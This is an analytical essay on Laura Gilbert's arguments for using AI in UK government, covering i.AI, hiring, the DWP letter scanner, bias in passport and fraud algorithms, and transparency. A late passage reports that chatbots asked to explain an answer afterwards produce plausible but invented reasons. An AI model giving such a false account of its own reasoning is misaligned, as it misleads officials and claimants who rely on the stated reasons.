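Gilbert argues in the article for using AI in policymaking, and on the podcast she described some tools the Tony Blair Institute was building. One would ask users about their audience, tone and main points before drafting a speech, because a chatbot given a vague request picks an angle for them. When she asked a chatbot about North Sea oil three times in the same words, she got a summary, an account of the commercial interests and a history. Another idea was for AI to produce wild, impossible policies, so that officials could ask which constraints were real. The institute was also working with a world leader who wanted to research briefings directly instead of waiting for staff to filter the information. Gilbert said that UK ministers get heavily filtered information about everything from evidence to problems in their own departments.

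The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* supports part of this. It says better-informed ministers could challenge officials more effectively, but could also become attached to superficial talking points that make good advice harder to give. The paper also warns that language models have little information about how institutions work behind the scenes, such as which rules people are gaming. This is a serious limit in Gilbert's example, because a model could easily have found published research on labelling but could have used what probation staff knew only if somebody had written it down.

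AI might also give earlier warning of failure. Padfield (2025), in *Why the policy profession must embrace AI*, made this part of i.AI's pitch to civil servants. No tool can read reoffending data before they exist, though it might spot missed appointments or rising caseloads. There is more evidence that officials will try such tools than that the tools improve policy. Nesta, an innovation charity, tested an AI system for finding policy evidence with 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care, according to Policy Atlas and Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*

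### Hiring and buying technology

In March 2025, Gilbert told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that many people in quite senior digital and data jobs were not technologists and that she would not hire them. The civil service mostly interviews candidates about their past behaviour, and she thought somebody with the right jargon on a CV could get through without being able to do the work. Her four-hour coding test was meant to prevent that. She tested private secretaries in a similar way, by having them turn five briefs into a minister's pack for the day.

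She also objected to the idea that a good senior official can run anything. When she applied for a leadership programme, the panel asked whether she was prepared to learn to run policy teams. She replied that she would be terrible at it and that the system should change instead. Early on, advisers had told her that for every technologist she should hire at least two "Whitehall sherpas", generalists who would translate for the engineers.

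Pay was less of an obstacle than MPs expected. Gilbert thought people would join for a couple of years if the work mattered and the salary was within about 30% of industry pay. But she blamed i.AI's strong political backing for the eight-month hiring freeze, which left the team without some of the skills it needed.

Richard Pope, the other witness, was more hopeful. He was the first product manager on GOV.UK, the government's main website, and said that every sizeable department now had really good digital people, which had not been true a decade earlier. The Department for Work and Pensions had a very difficult relationship with the original Government Digital Service, but ended up with what he called probably the best digital delivery team in the public sector. The two witnesses disagreed less than it seems. Pope was talking mainly about practitioners, while Gilbert was harshest about the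 people in charge, and they could both be right about a department where excellent engineers work for a director who cannot judge their work.

Gilbert told Computing that technology suppliers take advantage of officials who don't understand what they are buying, and charge government several times the real cost. She wanted people who had built similar systems to help write contracts, set a maximum price and make suppliers work alongside users. She said a supplier that disappears for four years comes back with something out of date.

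Gilbert told MPs that she had seen government spend roughly £250 million on data infrastructure programmes in four years, much of it for little value, though she said she did not have the exact number and named no programmes. When she arrived, officials gave her one day to read and approve a 200-page data strategy. She refused because she did not think it would solve the problem within five years.

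Her answer was to run government more like a hedge fund, with some safe investments, some risky ones and a willingness to drop whatever fails. Pope's evidence suggests that this could mean dropping useful projects too early. He said that Estonia's data exchange, which lets public bodies request information from one another, created no value until 50 services had joined. He had counted five data exchange projects in UK central government in ten years and wanted ministers to pick one and stick to it. Gilbert also asked for ten-year plans and protected budgets, so she was not proposing to cancel everything that starts slowly. But somebody would have to decide in advance what progress a slow project should show.

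### The system that a department blocked

In her evidence, Gilbert described a system that i.AI had piloted and evaluated. The prime minister, the secretary of state and the senior official responsible all wanted it, but the department's digital and data team did not, "and they won". Gilbert said it would probably never go into use. She concluded that a central team can deliver a stand-alone product such as a GOV.UK app, but that changing how a department works is much harder.

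Gilbert was in a good position to know who supported the system and what happened to it. Her account is decent evidence that a prime minister's backing is not always enough. It cannot show how often this happens or whether the department was wrong, especially as she named neither the department nor the system. The department's team might have been protecting its own area of responsibility, or it might have seen a security problem or a maintenance bill that i.AI would not have to pay. Gilbert told MPs that officials can reasonably feel threatened when a team with political backing arrives to change their work.

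Another witness, Joe Hill, partly supported her account. Hill, policy director at the think tank Reform and a former Treasury official, said that a digital project can have far more people across government checking its work than helping to deliver it. This suggests that obstruction is more than one founder's grievance, although Hill was describing checks by the Treasury and Cabinet Office, not resistance inside a department.

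Gilbert advises winning people over by starting with their problem. She told Rutkowska that people want something that makes their jobs easier, not AI for its own sake.

### The £45 billion estimate

The government has estimated that digitising public services could save £45 billion. Gilbert told MPs that she had seen the method behind some of these estimates and that several organisations had reached roughly the same number. She called it a reasonable guess, but did not think the size of the savings was the right question.

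She objected that the savings are not equally worth pursuing. Some are large and quick because they do not depend on old computer systems. Many others might take a team a year and a half to save 1%, when it could be doing something more useful. She wanted the government to replace the £45 billion total with a list of 15 to 25 things it would achieve, each with an evaluation. MPs could then also check whether a particular service had become cheaper or faster, whereas nobody can observe savings scattered across the public sector.

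Government is not yet good at evaluating its spending. Gilbert said that it had evaluated about 8% of its major spending in 2019 and now evaluated around half, though she would have to confirm the figures. She suggested that software should scan departments' funding bids and send back any without an evaluation plan before an official read them.

Pope was more worried about making savings the goal. Digitising a paper process nearly always saves money, he said, but projects justified mainly by savings tend to serve the public badly. He preferred to start small, find out what worked for users and let the savings follow. He also wondered whether ministers had "slightly painted themselves into a corner" by treating AI and savings as nearly the same thing. Parker recalls in *Harder, better, faster, stronger* that Oliver Dowden, who set up i.AI, had called AI a "silver bullet". Pope's counterexample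 was a set of new planning systems for local councils, which had saved officials a great deal of time and, as far as he knew, contained no AI.

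## What Gilbert says AI should and should not do in public services

Gilbert's favourite argument for AI is more about people's time than about saving money. Software takes over paperwork, and staff spend the hours it frees on the public. She calls this making government "more human", a phrase she used as a motto for i.AI and discussed in the ServiceNow podcast episode *Using AI to make Government more human*. In the DIGIT Expo keynote that Quinn reported, she admitted the idea sounds counterintuitive because people expect AI to take their jobs.

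Gilbert used schools as an example when she spoke to Harvey Nash, a technology recruitment company. She said, without naming a source, that half of UK teachers leave within four years. She said AI could do lesson plans and paperwork while teachers kept children safe and helped them develop socially. Caddy applies the same idea at Citizens Advice, where people go to talk to a person and the software helps that person answer.

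However, staff who save an hour on paperwork can spend it with the public only if their managers let them. Managers could cut posts instead, and Gilbert told Rutkowska that fewer civil servants would be better for the country "to some extent", because there isn't enough tax to pay for everything. Both aims are reasonable, but the same hour can't be used for both, and she has given no figures for how much more time staff spent with people after they started using a tool.

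### The letters at the Department for Work and Pensions

Gilbert's main example comes from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and the state pension. She said on Digitally Curious that it takes 50 weeks for someone at DWP to read a handwritten letter. Many people who write by hand cannot easily use online services, and some are so vulnerable that they have died before anybody replied. AI now goes through the letters as they arrive, and somebody phones the writers who seem to be in trouble. Developers mainly from the consultancy Accenture, not i.AI, built the tool in a joint team with DWP.

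The delay was real, but 50 weeks was probably the worst case. DWP (2024) wrote to members of the House of Lords that finding vulnerable people among about 22,000 letters a day now took "a day rather than weeks". If every letter had waited 50 weeks, DWP would have had about 5.5 million unread at any one time. Gilbert's statement to Rutkowska that it "could take" 50 weeks is more plausible.

DWP's official transparency record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, explains how the tool works. "Whitemail" is post that does not come on a DWP form. Software converts each scanned letter, including any handwriting, into text and removes personal details. BART, a fairly small language model from Facebook, then scores how well the text matches each of eight kinds of vulnerability, such as financial hardship, domestic abuse or suicide. Letters with high scores go on a daily list. Analysts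 check the list and pass cases to the relevant benefit teams, whose staff can open the original letter and decide whether to step in.

Gilbert called this sentiment analysis, which means judging the emotional tone of a text. Sorting by theme suits the purpose better, because someone can describe an eviction in a calm letter.

The scanner is a fair example of what she means by "more human". It brings some people to the attention of staff much sooner, and it does not answer letters or decide anyone's benefits. But it reorders the queue without shortening it. DWP kept its ordinary casework process, so a vulnerable person whom the model misses waits as long as before. At two minutes a letter, about 110 full-time staff could do a first reading of all 25,000 letters that now arrive each day, so the old delay was partly the result of a staffing decision.

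Nobody outside DWP can tell how many people the scanner misses. Before launch, the developers tested it on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters. Staff then reviewed its output every day and adjusted the thresholds. DWP says precision improved but gives no figures, and it does not say whether anybody reads a sample of the letters the scanner did not flag. In reply to a parliamentary question about the scanner's effectiveness, the minister cited its "positive impact on customer experience", also without figures (Western, 2025, *Department for Work and Pensions*).

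DWP has published figures for a similar tool, which looks for worrying words and phrases in online messages from people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), it catches 79.7% of urgent messages, and 15.3% of the messages it flags are urgent. About 1% of the messages in its training data were urgent. If that share holds for the two million messages it checks each month, it flags about 100,000, of which 16,000 are urgent, and misses another 4,000 urgent ones. That is useful for setting priorities, but only because case managers still read every message. The letter scanner uses a different method and could be better or worse.

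People who write to DWP are unlikely to know about the scanner. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) reported that an internal assessment concluded they "do not need to know about their involvement". Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, called it "deeply troubling" to process such sensitive information without claimants' knowledge and consent. In July 2025 the same minister, asked whether DWP informs claimants when algorithms assess their claims, pointed to its privacy notice (Western, 2025, *Social Security Benefits*). That notice, DWP's *Personal information charter*, covers AI and profiling in general terms but not the scanning of letters.

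DWP published the full transparency record in November 2025, about 20 months after the minister's letter to the Lords. The record is online, so people who write by hand because they lack access to digital services are the least likely to find it. Asking for consent first could delay help for someone in danger, but a sentence on DWP's letters would at least tell people what happens to their replies.

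### Decisions that people should keep

Gilbert has become more guarded about automation. She said in Global Government Forum's *Innovation 2023 five minutes with… 10 Downing Street chief analyst Laura Gilbert* (2023), "Everything that can be automated should be." She wanted people to concentrate on difficult judgements, invention and care, and perhaps to work fewer hours for the same pay. Two years later she told Rutkowska, "We don't think AI should make decisions for people."

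These statements differ less than they seem to. In 2023 she already wanted AI to assist human decisions, and in 2025 she said only that replacing them was not appropriate "most of the time", given the state of society and the technology. It is harder to say what counts as a decision. DWP's scanner does not determine who receives a benefit, but it affects whose letter a person opens first.

Another DWP model, which Gilbert does not discuss in these appearances, shows why this matters. Since 2021 it has flagged possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, which an official then approves or rejects. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) describes DWP's own analysis, which found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. The official may well approve the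 payment, but only after a check that a younger claimant was less likely to face, so leaving the final decision to a person does not remove the unfairness.

### Why AI systems turn out unfair

Gilbert thinks most unfair AI results from bad workmanship. She believes that nobody, except possibly marketing giants and social media platforms, sets out to build a discriminatory tool. Instead, she thinks the builders misunderstand the statistics or overlook biases in the data. She called this an "accidental professional failing" in the interview with Rutkowska, and warned the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it happens when departments retrain people who have no aptitude for AI work. To prevent it, she would hire experts, measure whether results differ between groups and invite outsiders to try to make the tool behave unfairly. On Digitally Curious she rejected the idea that regulation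 and ethical guidelines are the answer.

One of her examples is the software that has checked photos for online passport applications since 2016. BBC's *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women* (2020) reported that, in a test using over 1,000 photos of politicians, women with darker skin were more than twice as likely as lighter-skinned men to have a photo fail. Biometric Update's *UK passport biometric face scan system still favors white males* gives the failure rates as 22% for dark-skinned women, 15% for dark-skinned men, 14% for light-skinned women and 9% for light-skinned men. The problem is real, but Gilbert exaggerates it when she says the checker rejects black women twice as often as "everybody else".

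Before the passport photo check launched, the Home Office's own research had found that people with very light or very dark skin struggled to provide an acceptable photo. Officials launched the service anyway because they judged its overall performance good enough, according to BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin*. Applicants could override the check, which may have made the fault seem tolerable. Corrected software later became available, but the Passport Office had not installed it by March 2021, according to Biometric Update's *UK still to apply updates to biased biometric passport scanning software*.

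In a similar case, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition software was biased, after a review found that it misidentified women and Black and Asian people much more often than white men. Police forces then argued against a measure that addressed the problem, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

The problems with the 2020 exam grades were partly technical and partly the result of a policy choice. After the pandemic cancelled exams, an algorithm set grades based heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done. Nearly 40% of students got lower marks than expected, and the government backed down after protests. Better testing could have shown in advance who would lose out, but ministers and the exam regulator would still have had to decide whether to hold down a bright student's grade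 because earlier pupils had done badly.

Gilbert's other example is software that US courts and prisons use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. She told Rutkowska that it essentially kept all the black people in prison and released all the white people, which is plainly an exaggeration. She was more careful at DigiGov Expo where, according to Pignataro, she said that the software left out race but used other data that stood in for it, and that its owners kept it closed to public scrutiny.

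Testing can reveal differences between groups here too, but there are several ways to measure them. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people from each of two groups, one of which has a higher reoffending rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who would reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
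| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, but people in group A who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged. The designer can even out the false alarms only by making flags less reliable for one group or by missing more of its reoffenders. Technical skill is not enough to decide which of these is fairest. DWP's fraud model has the same problem. It refers foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, while officials reject referred requests from both groups at about the same rate.

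Gilbert is right that a team without the skill to test for bias will miss it. Even a skilled team needs suitable data, and DWP could fully test its fraud model on only one legally protected characteristic, age. Somebody must also have the power to stop a launch when the results are bad, and regulation is one way to give them that power. Gilbert is not against all rules, but told Harvey Nash that they should target outcomes, because rules about a specific technology soon go out of date. A legal limit on how far error rates may differ between groups would target outcomes, and might have stopped the passport checker in 2016.

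### Radical transparency and trust

Gilbert said at DIGIT Expo that people trust government less than they trust advertisers, and that only openness could change this. On a podcast from the consultancy EY, she said i.AI had built trust through "competency and intent". It published code, evaluations and failures so that outsiders could judge the work, and explained what its tools were for so that people could see whom they were meant to help.

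i.AI has largely kept to this. It published figures on how far reviewers agreed with Consult, and examples of MedGuard's mistakes. Gilbert's own post on the team's blog in December 2024, which Toth quotes, admitted to "abundant blockers, frustrations and false starts". But it left the starting rate out of Caddy's results. Gilbert also never named the finished system that a department refused to use, although other teams could probably learn more from that failure than from most of the successes.

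Much of government has been slower to be open about its algorithms. In 2021, ministers introduced a standard for publishing records of algorithms, but Trendall found that only nine of the 125 records online in April 2026 dated from before 2025. DWP withheld information from 17 fields in the record for its fraud model, saying the information could help fraudsters. The information regulator, the ICO, ordered DWP to disclose which other AI tools it planned to publish records for.

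Published code does little to help a claimant who doesn't know that software has scanned a letter. Richard Pope told MPs that public services should themselves help people understand their rights, the law behind a decision and when their data moves between departments. Gilbert agreed with him about transparency, but i.AI's blogs and videos reach only people who look for them.

Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the consultancy Careful Industries, told the same committee that government earns trust "by things working". She said most people rarely think about government and notice a service only when it fails. At an airport with no backup system and a flight only every other day, she had watched a traveller struggle with a QR code that would not scan. She worried about political messages that AI would "make everything magical", and expected a gap between the promised ease and people's real lives.

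Coldicutt wanted government to fix particular services that go wrong for vulnerable people, then use detailed qualitative research to check whether the services had improved. The letter scanner fits the first part of that advice, but DWP has not published what happened to the people on its daily lists. Coldicutt also disliked how often technologists declare a service unfit for purpose and its staff unable to do the job. She did not name Gilbert, who had told the committee earlier that morning that there were many senior digital staff in government she would not hire.

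### Alarm about AI, and about doing without it

Early in the ChatGPT boom, Gilbert met Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 and began warning the public about AI. She said on Digitally Curious that Hinton "terrified" her and that she started work in government to get other people worried too. The government's AI safety summit and safety taskforce came afterwards, but she did not say how much her efforts contributed to them.

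She then decided that government was worrying too much about what other people might do with AI and too little about the risk of not using it. She argued that the NHS could not go on costing more indefinitely, and that without cheaper preventive care and administration, "we are just going to decay". She said government needed the best AI people, just as a bank hires the best hackers for protection, both to deal with the risks and to improve services.

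That is a good reason to try AI in hospitals, provided the tools work. It does not address Hinton's warnings, because faster paperwork does not protect a hospital from a dangerous model built by somebody else. The same engineers could in principle work on both problems, but nearly all the i.AI tools Gilbert describes are for public services.

Gilbert expects job losses, including in her own field. She told Rutkowska that large parts of software engineering and data science could be automated, and that one of i.AI's first projects, Consult, was meant to "replace analysts". She hoped people could retrain for growing industries. She told Harvey Nash that a few years earlier she would have expected robots to replace shelf stackers, not AI to affect photographers and software engineers. That is a good reason to distrust predictions about which jobs will disappear, but it also undermines her assurance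 in the same interview that there is no reason to be frightened for young people. Coldicutt told MPs that she had sat through 15 years of meetings about jobs that technology would displace, and that the changes always came more slowly than advertised.

Gilbert also warns people not to trust a chatbot's account of its own reasoning. She said on the podcast that if somebody asks for reasons after getting an answer, the model is "faking the reasoning". It produces a plausible justification that may have little to do with how it reached the answer. This does no harm in brainstorming, where an invented reason can still prompt a useful idea. But if an official copied one into a benefits decision, the claimant would have to appeal against false reasons. The DigiGov session included a similar medical example, in which a doctor cannot tell whether a model has responded to signs of disease in a scan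 or to a quirk of the image.

Pignataro's list of dangers from that session includes "catastrophic outcomes", alongside disinformation, fraud and an obsolete workforce, but does not explain what the catastrophe would be. Gilbert says almost nothing in these appearances about whether advanced AI could escape human control. She does not say which of Hinton's warnings frightened her, how likely she thinks such an outcome is or what government should do to prevent it. Her silence is not evidence that she thinks the danger is small, because the podcast's host did not follow up her remark about Hinton and most of her audiences wanted to hear about public services.

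### Two futures and free public tools

When interviewers ask what will happen next, Gilbert usually describes two possible futures. In one, she told Schenker in *Interview Of The Week*, big technology companies dominate, the rich get much richer, more people lose their jobs and health services favour white people even more than they do now. In the other, everybody gets a good education, a decent standard of living and preventive healthcare. On *Digitally Curious*, she added that the second future would probably involve a basic income. She calls the outcome a choice and refuses to predict it.

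This fits her doubts about forecasting but leaves open who makes the choice. She asks engineers to build with good intentions and consumers to reject harmful products. But people on benefits cannot switch from the DWP to another provider, and a basic income would depend much more on Parliament and taxes than on what engineers build.

Gilbert's most practical proposal is to build free public tools. The Tony Blair Institute's Promethean Project aims to bring governments and companies together to write open-source software that anyone can use and adapt. The software is meant especially for governments that cannot afford enough engineers. Gilbert told Harvey Nash that the project would begin with a large hackathon in May, most likely May 2026. Uses suggested at DigiGov included fighting human trafficking and planning cities.

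Software costs almost nothing to copy, so one good tool could help many countries, but maintaining it costs much more. Even for one charity in one country, making Caddy reliable took far longer than building the prototype. Other governments would also have to adapt a tool to their own laws and languages. The governments that most need free software have few engineers, and by Gilbert's argument about hiring, they would struggle to judge the software's quality or fix it when it broke.
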